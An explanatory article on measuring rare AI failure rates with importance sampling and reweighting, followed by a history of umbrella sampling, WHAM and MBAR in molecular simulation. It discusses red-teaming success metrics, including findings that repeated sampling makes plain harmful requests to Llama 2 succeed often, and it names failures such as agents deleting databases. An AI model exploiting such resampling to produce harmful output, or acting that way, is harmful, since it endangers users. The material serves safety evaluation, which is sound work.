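# Estimating rare AI failure rates by biased sampling and reweighting

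## Why small failure rates are hard to measure, and how reweighting helps

A failure rate is the probability that an AI system, in ordinary use, produces a specified bad outcome, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or a coding agent deleting a database without being asked. Some of the failures that worry developers most are rare, occurring in perhaps one conversation in a hundred thousand, so a test of ordinary size will usually contain none. The standard statistical remedy is importance sampling, in which the tester draws cases from a distribution that produces failures often, then multiplies each failure by a factor that corrects for the bias. Statisticians use this method to estimate the chance that an insurer collapses or a power grid blacks out, and since 2024 several research groups have applied it to language models.

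Rare failures matter because of scale. At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means a hundred failures a day. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure mode, while one that is too high can raise false alarms or misdirect auditors.

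### Hit rates and failure rates

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Red-teamers look where failures are likely, so their hit rate, the share of tests that produce a failure, depends mostly on where they look.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports how often GPT-5.5 violated the harassment policy in difficult conversations and estimates how often it would do so in typical ones. GPT-5.5 broke the policy 17.8% of the time on a set of conversations that OpenAI had built around cases its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to recent, broadly representative ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would count as potential violations. The first figure is about 320 times the second. The exact ratio is not very meaningful, since the two figures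 come from different pipelines and OpenAI calls the second pipeline experimental. But a large gap is to be expected, and the card warns that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning.

To put the difference in symbols, write $p(x)$ for the reference distribution, the probability of each case $x$ under the conditions the tester cares about. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the judge (a rule, a classifier or another language model) counts $x$ as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

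$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

A red-teamer draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, and measures the hit rate $r = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x)$. This rate averages $f$ over $q$, whereas $\mu$ averages it over $p$, so we can't calculate $\mu$ from $r$ without knowing how $q$ relates to $p$.

Reported success rates can also rest on different definitions of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack got 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the best-scoring one succeeded, while the second got only one response. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$, so the comparison is weak evidence about which attack is better. They then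 sent plain harmful requests, without any attack, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, trying each one 50 times at a setting that makes responses very random. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

The judge's errors distort the measured failure rate more as failures get rarer. If the true rate is $\mu$, and the judge catches a share $t$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $e$ of harmless outputs, the expected measured rate is $t\mu + e(1-\mu)$, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. If $\mu = 10^{-5}$ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, the measured rate is about $10^{-3}$, a hundred times too high, and almost all flagged outputs are harmless.

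### Where the chance comes from

"How often does the model fail?" can mean three different things, depending on what the tester lets vary.

In the first setting, only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw prompts from a distribution with an explicit formula and have the model always output its top-scoring next token (a word or word fragment). Each prompt then either triggers the failure or doesn't, and $\mu$ is the probability that a prompt drawn from this distribution triggers it.

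A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and let the response vary, since deployed models normally sample each token from a computed distribution. Yang and colleagues use this approach, as do *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). Here $\mu$ applies to only that prompt and doesn't measure how many users will type it.

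In deployment, both the prompt and the reply are random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulate this by sampling real conversations at random as prompts and having a new model write the next reply. The overall failure rate is then the average of each prompt's own failure rate.

The same average failure rate can come from very different patterns of failure across prompts. An overall rate of $10^{-5}$ could mean that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in 100,000 tries. Someone who retries a single typical prompt a thousand times has almost no chance of seeing a failure in the first case and about a 1% chance in the second. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of Llama 2's responses, the average success rate of harmful requests stayed near 20% over most of the range,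 but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries climbed because many requests that had practically never worked began to work occasionally.

### The cost of counting

The obvious way to measure $\mu$ is naive sampling: take $n$ draws from $p$ and report the fraction that fail. This is right on average. Its standard error, relative to the thing it measures, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}.$$

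Since $n\mu$ is the expected number of failures in the sample, precision depends on how many failures the tester sees, and hardly at all on how many successes. An error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means $10^7$ draws for $\mu = 10^{-5}$ and $10^{11}$ for $\mu = 10^{-9}$. Owen (2018) works out the second case in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on importance sampling.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured small rates directly by generating 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all. On a given prompt, a behaviour with probability $10^{-5}$ then turns up about 500 times, which brings the relative error under 5%. This was feasible because the model had only 0.8 billion parameters, the responses stopped at 50 tokens, and the judge was a text-matching rule that took almost no compute. A billion samples would be infeasible for a frontier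 model working for an hour on a coding task, with a second model reading each transcript. Williams and colleagues, working at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments, and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three turns in 100,000.

A small test usually finds no failures, and people tend to read too much into that result. If the true failure rate is $\mu$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ draws is $(1-\mu)^n \approx e^{-n\mu}$, which equals 5% when $\mu$ is about $3/n$. So 10,000 draws without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3 in 10,000, but they don't distinguish among the rates below that. A model that fails once in 100,000 draws would pass the same test 90% of the time, and Wu and Hilton point out that a sample average of zero can't be used to tell a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of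 $10^{-20}$.

Reporting a nonzero estimate doesn't solve this problem. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the failure rate as $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ for $k$ failures in $n$ draws, so that they can take ratios of rates when a count is zero. With no failures in 10,000 draws, the estimate is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which depends only on the number of draws. The $3/n$ bound also applies only to the distribution the draws came from. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

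### The reweighting identity

Suppose the tester draws from a proposal $q$ that produces failures much more often. Multiply and divide each term of the failure rate by $q(x)$:

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$. Each failure now counts for $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, its importance weight, instead of 1. If the proposal makes a case 500 times more likely than ordinary use does, that case counts for 1/500. With $n$ draws $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$, the estimate is

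$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

This is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly $\mu$, provided two things hold.

The tester has to compute $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for every hit, but not for the other draws, which contribute zero whatever their weight. This is easy for a model's responses if the tester has the token probabilities, because the probability of a response is their product. It is hard for prompts, because nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given sentence, and a human red-teamer cannot say how likely they were to think of a particular attack. Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by choosing artificial prompt distributions in which every token is independent of the rest.

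The proposal $q$ must also give nonzero probability to every failure that can occur under $p$. If $q$ leaves out a class of failures, the estimate converges to the true rate minus that class's contribution, and more draws from $q$ will not reveal the omission.

If the tester knows $p/q$ only up to a constant factor, they can divide the sum of the weights on failures by the sum of all the weights, which cancels the constant. Owen describes the drawbacks of this self-normalised version. The weights of harmless draws now affect the estimate, and $q$ has to cover everything $p$ covers, not just the failures. Even with the best possible proposal, which draws failures half the time, the relative error can't fall below roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$.

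For the ordinary estimator no such floor exists. The ideal proposal is the failure posterior, the reference distribution restricted to failures: $q^*(x) = p(x)f(x)/\mu$. Every draw from it is a hit and every weight equals $\mu$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Of course, writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $\mu$, which is what the tester set out to find. It serves as a target, and Yang and colleagues split the variance of any real proposal into two ways of missing it:

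$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term measures how rare hits are, so it shrinks as the hit rate $r$ grows. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures among the proposal's hits differs from the mix in the failure posterior. It is zero when all hits carry the same weight. A red team that pursues only a high hit rate is trying to shrink the first term, and it can easily make the second very large by finding one trick that always works and repeating it.

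### A worked example

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic falls in some region A, perhaps questions about mixing medications. The model fails on 1% of the prompts in A and never fails anywhere else. The true failure rate is $0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$.

A tester with a budget of 10,000 prompts draws half from A and half from the rest, keeping the natural proportions within each part. The 5,000 draws from A give about 50 hits. Region A holds 0.1% of the traffic and 50% of the tests, so each hit has weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimate is

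$$\hat\mu = \frac{50 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-5}.$$

| | Naive sampling | Half the draws from A |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected hits | 0.1 | 50 |
| Raw hit rate (expected) | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Estimate after weighting (expected) | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Relative error | about 316% | about 14% |

The raw hit rate of 0.5% is 500 times too high. Substituting $r = 0.005$ and $\chi^2 = 0$ into the variance formula gives a relative error of $\sqrt{199/10{,}000}$, or 14%. Because $\chi^2 = 0$, all of this error comes from the scarcity of hits. Naive sampling would need about five million draws to reach the same error, and 10,000 draws would most likely yield no failures.

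Drawing every sample from A would double the hits and reduce the error to 10%, but it would violate the coverage condition if anything outside A ever failed, and the tester doesn't know in advance whether anything does. The 5,000 draws from outside A give some protection against this, but not much. Each has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a hit in A, so a single failure there would add $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to the estimate, twenty times the true rate. A single false alarm by the judge would do the same, so it's worth rereading every hit from outside A by hand.

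### Counting what the sample is worth

Real proposals rarely give equal weights. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights $n_e$ is the actual number of draws, and when one weight dwarfs the others it falls towards 1.

Owen's lectures include an example in which importance sampling works badly with one sampling distribution and well with another. A software project has ten tasks with random durations and takes about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. Naive sampling produced 2 such cases in 10,000, which suggests a probability of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Owen then tried importance sampling with the mean duration of every task multiplied by four. Long projects became common, but the effective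 sample size of 10,000 draws was only 4.9, and one draw held 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was about 7,470 and the estimate was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than naive sampling would have given, and the new estimate showed that the naive one was about six times too high. The first attempt did worse because it also stretched tasks that had little to do with the delay, and each unnecessary change made the weights more uneven.

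The effective sample size depends on which draws go into the formula. In the region-A example, all 10,000 draws together have an effective sample size of about 5,000, but that figure has almost no bearing on the error in the estimated failure rate. The 50 hits have an effective sample size of 50, which gives the 14% error ($1/\sqrt{50}$). Owen also cautions that the formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, when the two are linked. The formula also uses only the weights of the samples that were drawn. Yang and colleagues, who use effective sample size to adjust their proposal during training, say that observed weights cannot establish that the proposal covers failures nobody has drawn.

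### Two directions of mismatch

To compare a proposal's hits with the failure posterior, researchers often use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. It is zero when the distributions match, and its value depends on which one the average is taken over. Forward KL averages over the failure posterior, which describes failures as they really occur, so it measures how badly the proposal under-represents them. Reverse KL averages over the proposal's own hits, so it measures how far the proposal over-represents the failures it finds. Xun and colleagues describe the two as measures of coverage and realism, respectively.

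Suppose failures come in two equally common kinds, and 99% of the failures the proposal samples are of the first kind. With natural logarithms, forward KL is about 1.6 and reverse KL about 0.64. If the proposal stops sampling the second kind entirely, forward KL becomes infinite, but reverse KL rises only to 0.69, even though the proposal now misses half of all failures.

Forward KL is more informative but harder to estimate, because it requires draws from the failure posterior, which the tester lacks. Reverse KL can be estimated from the proposal's own hits, given the failure rate or some estimate of it. The $\chi^2$ in the variance formula can also be estimated from those hits, but badly. In the 99-to-1 case its true value is about 24, so 50 hits have an effective sample size of about two. Yet in 60% of runs all 50 hits will be of the first kind. Their weights will then be equal, so the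 estimated effective sample size will be 50, and the estimated failure rate will be about half the true rate. Yang and colleagues built a toy example of this sort, in which most batches missed the neglected failures and badly underestimated $\chi^2$, while the reverse KL estimates stayed close to the truth. Stable estimates are useful for training a proposal, but they are weaker evidence that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

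A common precaution is to sample from a mixture of proposals. Owen describes the defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws, say a tenth, from the reference distribution itself, so that no weight can exceed 10. This gives only modest protection for rare failures, because it guarantees roughly what naive sampling would achieve with a tenth of the budget, and naive sampling was inadequate even with the full budget. A mixture can also include one proposal for each known way of failing, with each hit's weight computed from its probability under the whole mixture. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* notes that importance sampling from a mixture is often called umbrella sampling, an older name from molecular simulation.

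## Umbrella sampling in molecular simulation, 1977 to 2008

Chemists have used biased sampling since the 1970s to estimate how often molecules enter rare states. Their reference distribution comes from physics. At temperature $T$, the probability $p(x)$ of an arrangement of atoms $x$ with energy $E(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-E(x)/kT}$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, so high-energy arrangements are rare. A simulator can compute this expression for any arrangement, but it can't compute the constant needed to turn it into a probability, because that constant is a sum over every possible arrangement. The basic importance-sampling estimator needs $p(x)$ exactly, so chemists had to find a version that works without the constant.

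Researchers in molecular simulation usually report a probability as a free energy, $F = -kT \ln p$, so modest free energies correspond to tiny probabilities. Xie, Winkler and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* that at 300 K, a protein whose folded state is 5 kcal/mol more stable than its unfolded state will be unfolded in about one sample in 4,400. If the difference is 10 kcal/mol, which they call moderately stable, it will be unfolded in one in 19 million.

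Simulations also move in small steps. In the Metropolis algorithm (1953), the program moves a particle slightly at random and computes the change in energy $\Delta E$. If the energy falls, it keeps the move. If the energy rises, it keeps the move with probability $e^{-\Delta E/kT}$, and otherwise counts the old arrangement again. Given enough steps, the simulation visits every arrangement with the right frequency, but it may stay in one group of common states for the whole run. Xie and colleagues distinguish this slow mixing from the problem of rare states. Even a simulation that jumped freely among arrangements would hardly ever visit a state with probability $10^{-8}$.

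### The 1977 method

Torrie and Valleau (1977), in *Nonphysical Sampling Distributions in Monte Carlo Free-Energy Estimation*, set out to estimate the free-energy difference between a fluid and a reference system. When both are at the same temperature, this difference equals $-kT \ln \langle e^{-\Delta U/kT} \rangle_0$, where $\Delta U$ is the difference between the two systems' energies for the same arrangement and $\langle\cdot\rangle_0$ is an average over the reference system. This average is hard to estimate because the arrangements that contribute most to it almost never occur in the reference system.

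Torrie and Valleau's solution was to sample from a distribution that describes no physical system at all. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a score $s(x)$, a number that tracks progress from the common states towards the rare ones. Torrie and Valleau used an energy difference. Simulators call the score a reaction coordinate or collective variable, and often use a distance or an angle.
2. Choose a positive bias $w(s)$ that is large where the reference distribution puts little probability.
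3. Run the simulation so that it visits $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,w(s(x))$. In the Metropolis algorithm this only requires multiplying the factor $e^{-\Delta E/kT}$ by the ratio of the new bias to the old one, and keeping the move with that probability (or always, if the product exceeds 1).
4. Recover the average of any quantity $A$ under the reference distribution from averages over the biased run, written $\langle\cdot\rangle_w$:

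$$\langle A \rangle_0 = \frac{\langle A/w \rangle_w}{\langle 1/w \rangle_w}.$$

The letter $w$ is confusing here because statisticians often use it for the importance weight, which in this formula is proportional to $1/w$. To see why the formula works, let $Z = \sum_x p(x)w(s(x))$ be the constant that normalises the biased distribution. The numerator is then $\langle A\rangle_0/Z$ and the denominator is $1/Z$, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. If $A$ is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, the ratio is the failure rate.

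This is the self-normalised form of importance sampling. It is consistent (it converges to the right answer as the sample grows), but it isn't exactly unbiased, unlike the estimator with known, normalised $p$ and $q$. With a single draw, the two factors of $1/w$ cancel and the estimate is just $A(x)$, so its expected value is the average under the biased distribution instead of the target distribution. For independent draws, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the random error in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the random error is much larger than the bias in large samples.

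### Five levels of severity

Suppose a system has five levels of severity $s$, numbered 0 to 4, each ten times rarer than the one below. The top level has probability $10^{-4}/1.1111 = 9.0 \times 10^{-5}$. The bias $w = 10^s$ offsets this decline, so a biased run of 10,000 draws visits each level about 2,000 times.

| Level | Unbiased visits (expected) | Bias $w$ | Biased visits (expected) | Visits divided by $w$ | Estimated probability |
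|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 900 | 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.0090 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.00090 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.000090 |

The fifth column adds up to 2,222.2, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. If the draws are independent, the estimate for level 4 has a relative error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need about 12 million draws to do as well. If the normalising constant were known, the error would be 2%, so not knowing it adds only about one percentage point. The finite-sample bias of the ratio is only about 0.04% of the true value.

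A Metropolis simulation can't jump directly between level 0 and level 4, so it needs the 6,000 draws on levels 1 to 3 to get from one to the other. If the draws were independent, using that many on the middle levels would be wasteful, because the ratio estimator would do best with about half its draws at level 4 and nearly all the rest at level 0. *Umbrella sampling* (Kästner, 2011), a review of the method, traces the name to the way the bias connects regions that would otherwise be separate.

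According to *A Methodological Shift in Monte Carlo Simulations*, a set of notes on the 1977 paper, Torrie and Valleau's weights for one fluid of 32 particles ranged from 1 to 1,500,000, and the method could measure probability densities as small as $10^{-8}$. For 32 particles of a standard model fluid, two biased runs covered every temperature from the triple point to twice the critical temperature. The free energies matched conventional calculations within statistical error (−3.236 against −3.25 at one temperature).

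### Finding the bias

In the example, the bias was easy to choose because the probabilities were already known. In general, the bias that makes a run visit every state equally often is $w(s) = 1/p(s)$, so finding it requires the probabilities that the run is meant to estimate. Any positive bias gives the right answer in the limit of a long run, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise, sometimes so much that the run is useless.

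Torrie and Valleau found their bias by trial and error. They started with a short unbiased run and broadened the distribution in stages through further short runs, a procedure they called "rather inelegant". Berg (2016), in *A brief history of the introduction of generalized ensembles*, judges that the early gains over ordinary simulation were at most a factor of 10 to 20. He quotes two chemists who, ten years later, still blamed the method's limited use on the difficulty of finding weights. Berg helped develop a rival method, but Mezei (1987), in *Adaptive Umbrella Sampling*, also tried to solve the problem of finding weights, with a procedure that adjusts the bias automatically as results come in.

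The multicanonical method, which Berg and Thomas Neuhaus introduced in the early 1990s, has a more precise target, which is to visit all energies equally often. They found the weights for a small system, extrapolated them to a slightly larger one, corrected them there, and repeated. For the ten-state Potts model, a model of magnetism, Berg reports improvements by a factor of about $10^5$ over ordinary simulation. The model also provided an unusually fair test, because other physicists found the exact answer only after the simulation result was published. The quantity tested was an interface tension, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a rare state and that of a common one. The simulation gave 0.0978 with a stated error of 0.00075, and the exact value is 0.0947. An error of about 3% is good for such a calculation, but it is about four times the stated error.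 Berg says that a better extrapolation to large systems removes the discrepancy.

### Joining windows with WHAM

Researchers can split the range into overlapping windows and run a separate simulation in each, instead of finding one bias for the whole range. A common choice is a spring-like bias that pulls the score towards the centre $c_i$ of window $i$, with energy $\tfrac{K}{2}(s - c_i)^2$, or equivalently $w_i(s) = e^{-K(s-c_i)^2/2kT}$. Kästner calls the spring strength $K$ the only critical decision. A spring that is too weak can't hold the simulation in a rare region, while one that is too strong makes each window so narrow that neighbouring windows no longer overlap. Researchers can fill any gaps by adding more windows afterwards.

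Each window shows how probable the scores inside it are relative to one another, but not relative to the rest of the range. Suppose one window, covering levels 0 to 2, shows that level 2 is a hundredth as likely as level 0, and another, covering levels 2 to 4, shows that level 4 is a hundredth as likely as level 2. Level 4 is then $10^{-4}$ times as likely as level 0. Splitting, a method that engineers later used to test driving systems, also multiplies larger probabilities to get a small one. An early success with windows came from David Chandler's 1987 textbook, which by Berg's account used ten of them on a 20-by-20 grid of model magnets to reach states that ordinary simulation suppresses by six to seven orders of magnitude.

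Matching neighbouring windows by eye works when only two overlap. With three or more at the same point, the answer depends on which pair the simulator matches. The weighted histogram analysis method (WHAM), which Kumar, Bouzida and colleagues (1992), in *The Weighted Histogram Analysis Method for Free-Energy Calculations on Biomolecules*, adapted from earlier work in physics, uses all the windows at once. Divide the score into bins, let $n_i(s)$ be the number of samples from window $i$ in bin $s$, and let $N_i$ be the total from that window. When the bias depends only on the score and all runs are at the same temperature, the WHAM equations are

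$$\hat p(s) = \frac{\sum_i n_i(s)}{\sum_i N_i\, w_i(s)/\hat z_i}, \qquad \hat z_i = \sum_s w_i(s)\,\hat p(s).$$

The constant $z_i$ normalises window $i$, so a bin with probability $p(s)$ should receive $N_i\,w_i(s)\,p(s)/z_i$ visits from that window. The first equation therefore divides the visits a bin received by the visits it should receive per unit of probability. Each equation needs the result of the other, so the program starts from a guess and alternates between them until the values stop changing. In the two-window example, with 6,000 samples from each window and a bias of $10^s$ inside each, level 2 receives 4,000 visits and the other levels 2,000 each. The denominator doubles at level 2 because both windows contribute there, so the estimates for successive levels differ by a factor of ten, as they should.

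Kumar and colleagues tested WHAM on a 31-atom building block of DNA. The score was the angle that describes the shape of the molecule's sugar ring. After the first four runs, WHAM's built-in error estimate showed large errors around one rarely visited shape, so they added six runs, mostly with a stronger bias towards that shape. The equations converged in fewer than 20 rounds from any starting guess and gave a barrier of about 2.5 kcal/mol. That corresponds to a state only about 70 times rarer than the most common one, so the test is better evidence that the method works on a realistic molecule than that it can reach very rare events.

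### Removing the bins with MBAR

WHAM treats all samples in a bin as equivalent. Wide bins therefore blur the result, but narrow bins contain few samples, and the number of bins can grow exponentially with the number of simulations if each has a different kind of bias. *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (Shirts and Chodera, 2008) introduced the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which uses individual samples instead of bins. MBAR generalises a formula that Charles Bennett published in 1976 for two simulations.

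Pool all $N$ samples from the $K$ windows and call them $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The MBAR equations, one for each window $i$, are

$$\hat f_i = -\ln \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-u_i(x_n)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} N_k\, e^{\hat f_k - u_k(x_n)}}.$$

Here $u_k(x) = E(x)/kT - \ln w_k(s(x))$ is the energy in window $k$, including the bias, in units of $kT$, so $e^{-u_k(x)}$ is the unnormalised probability of $x$ in that window. The unknown $f_k$ is minus the logarithm of the window's normalising constant, so $e^{\hat f_k - u_k(x)}$ estimates the normalised probability. Multiplying by $N_k$, the number of samples from window $k$, gives the expected number of times $x$ appears among them. The denominator adds these expected counts over all windows, and the sum over $n$ then estimates window $i$'s normalising constant using the samples from every window.

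The unknowns appear on both sides, so the program solves the equations by repeated substitution, which Shirts and Chodera say converges from any starting point. Adding the same number to every $\hat f_i$ changes nothing, so the program sets one of them to zero. It can then calculate averages under the reference distribution, which has energy $u_0(x) = E(x)/kT$ and need not have produced any samples itself:

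$$\hat A = \sum_{n=1}^N W_n\, A(x_n), \qquad W_n = \frac{e^{\hat f_0 - u_0(x_n)}}{\sum_{k=1}^K N_k\, e^{\hat f_k - u_k(x_n)}},$$

where $\hat f_0$ is the value that makes the weights $W_n$ add up to 1. The energy $E(x_n)$ cancels between the top and bottom of $W_n$, leaving only the biases, which the simulator chose and therefore knows. With a single window, $W_n$ is proportional to $1/w$ and the formula reduces to Torrie and Valleau's ratio.

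Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*, explains MBAR more simply as importance sampling from a mixture. The pooled samples behave like draws from a mixture of all the windows, and $W_n$ is the reference probability divided by $N$ times the mixture probability. MBAR differs from ordinary sampling with a mixture proposal only in having to estimate each component's normalising constant from the same samples. Researchers have since applied MBAR to language models.

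Shirts and Chodera demonstrated MBAR on laboratory recordings of a DNA hairpin (a strand folded back on itself) pulled with 16 different constant forces. They estimated the probability of each extension at one force, 14.19 piconewtons, where some extensions are rare. Pooling all 16 recordings made the error bars for the rare extensions more than ten times smaller than using only the recording at that force. Sixteen times as much data at that force would have made them only about four times smaller, so most of the gain came from recordings in which those extensions were common.

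In large samples, MBAR has the lowest variance of any known estimator for this kind of data, but it can't make up for anything the samples miss.

### Where umbrella sampling fails

If the two windows in the example covered levels 0 to 2 and levels 3 to 4, no sample would connect them, and the MBAR equations would have a solution for every possible relative height. A thin overlap is more dangerous because the program still returns a definite answer. If the upper window visits level 2 only ten times, its height relative to the lower window has an error of about 30%. The estimate for level 4 then has that error too, even if the window visits level 4 many thousands of times. Extra assumptions about the answer are a risky substitute for samples. Feddersen and Biggin (2026), in *Umbrella Sampling Workflows for Fast-Converging PMF Calculations without Artificial WHAM Constraints*, studied small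 molecules crossing cell-like membranes. They found that forcing the free-energy profile to be the same on both sides introduced large errors when sampling was insufficient, and they advise against it.

A bad score is harder to detect. The bias helps the simulation move along the score but not in any other direction. *Combine Umbrella Sampling with Integrated Tempering Method for Efficient and Accurate Calculation* (2013) gives an example with two routes between the same pair of states, separated by a high-energy barrier at right angles to the score. A simulation on one route can fill every bin without ever visiting the other. If 90% of the level-4 cases lie beyond such a barrier, the estimate will be about $9 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times too low. With a bias tuned to equalise visits, the estimated error will still be about 3%.

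A hidden barrier can sometimes be detected from its effects on the simulation. *Efficiency analysis of reaction rate calculation methods using analytical models I* describes hysteresis, in which a simulation moved along the score stays stuck on the side it came from, so raising the score and then lowering it give different results. Kästner notes that a poor score can make a barrier look too high, because the simulation took an unfavourable path, or too low, because the system changed abruptly between one window and the next in a way the score didn't capture. In the second case, the average structure jumps between neighbouring windows, which a simulator can check.

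Slow mixing is a problem even without a complete blockage, because successive samples resemble each other. The statistical inefficiency $g = 1 + 2\tau$ measures this, where $\tau$ is the number of steps over which samples stay correlated. $N$ correlated samples give about as precise an estimate as $N/g$ independent ones. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, $g$ was between 1 and 4. If it were 100 in the five-level example, the 10,000 samples would be equivalent to 100 independent ones and the 3% error would become 30%. Shirts and Chodera warn that applying MBAR's error formula to correlated samples can severely understate the error, and they recommend keeping only about every $g$-th sample. *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* (Li, Van Koten and colleagues, 2022) derives an error formula that allows for correlation and shows how much each window contributes to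 the error. In their tests, slow mixing within individual windows contributed considerably to the total. Both methods estimate the correlation from the run itself, so they can't account for moves so slow that they never occurred during the run.

Xie and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, avoid slow mixing by replacing the step-by-step simulation with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates each protein structure independently. Rare states are still rare in the model's samples. They estimate that finding enough unfolded samples of a protein with a stability of 10 kcal/mol would take about a year on one graphics processor. So they bias the diffusion model along a score and combine the windows with MBAR, which cuts the time to minutes or hours. The result describes the diffusion model's distribution, so it is accurate for the real protein only to the extent that the model is.

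### Error bounds for finite samples

Most of the theory behind these methods describes what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity. Lee, Santana-Gijzen and Weare (2026), in *Sampling with collective variables*, proved bounds on the relative error for finite samples. They analysed a relative of MBAR called the eigenvector method for umbrella sampling (EMUS). It builds a matrix of overlaps, $F_{ij}$, by averaging $w_j/\sum_k w_k$ over the samples from window $i$. The normalising constants satisfy $z_j = \sum_i z_i F_{ij}$, so the program can find them with ordinary linear algebra. The simplified form of their theorem rests on these assumptions:

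- The windows cover a bounded region of scores that contains almost all of the reference distribution and almost all of the rare event.
- Probability varies smoothly along the score and never falls off too steeply, since a steep drop would leave neighbouring windows with little overlap.
- The score responds to changes in the arrangement everywhere in the region, and the average force along it doesn't vary too much among arrangements with the same score.
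- With the score held fixed, everything else mixes quickly. A constant $C$ measures how quickly, and a hidden barrier makes $C$ large.
- The score alone determines whether the event has occurred, and the scores that count as the event form a convex region that isn't too thin. (A separate version covers quantities that vary smoothly with the score.)

Under these conditions, the estimate $\hat\mu$ satisfies $|\ln \hat\mu - \ln \mu| \le \epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each window supplies

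$$N = \frac{e^{\tilde O(d^3)}}{\delta}\;\mathrm{poly}\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon},\, C,\, \dots\right)^{d}$$

independent samples. Here $d$ is the number of scores in use, $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors, and the dots stand for constants that describe the other assumptions. The time needed to produce each sample is roughly proportional to $C$.

The probability $\mu$ doesn't appear in the bound, whereas the computation needed for naive sampling grows as $1/\mu$. Rarity affects the bound only indirectly, since a rarer event usually lies farther along the score and requires windows over a longer range. The total number of variables, which may be in the thousands, doesn't appear explicitly either. The number of scores appears in the exponent, which Lee and colleagues consider unavoidable, so adding a second or third score to get around a hidden barrier can require much more computation.

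The bounds are too loose for deciding how long to run a simulation. One of the intermediate results requires at least $32mL^2/(\epsilon_w^2 c\,\delta_w)$ samples per window to estimate the normalising constants accurately, where $L$ is the number of windows, $m$ the number of overlapping pairs, $c$ the smallest overlap along the chain connecting them, $\epsilon_w$ the tolerance and $\delta_w$ the allowed chance of failure. For five windows in a row with $c = 0.1$, $\epsilon_w = 0.1$ and $\delta_w = 0.05$, that is 64 million samples per window. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement scales. For example, halving the overlap doubles the number of samples required. Lee and colleagues also note that their proof assumes independent samples and discards the weakest overlaps from the matrix, while practitioners usually work with correlated samples and may not need to discard anything.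 The bound on mixing time is the hardest part to apply, because it requires a value for $C$, and if a simulation has never crossed a hidden barrier, its output does not show that $C$ is large.

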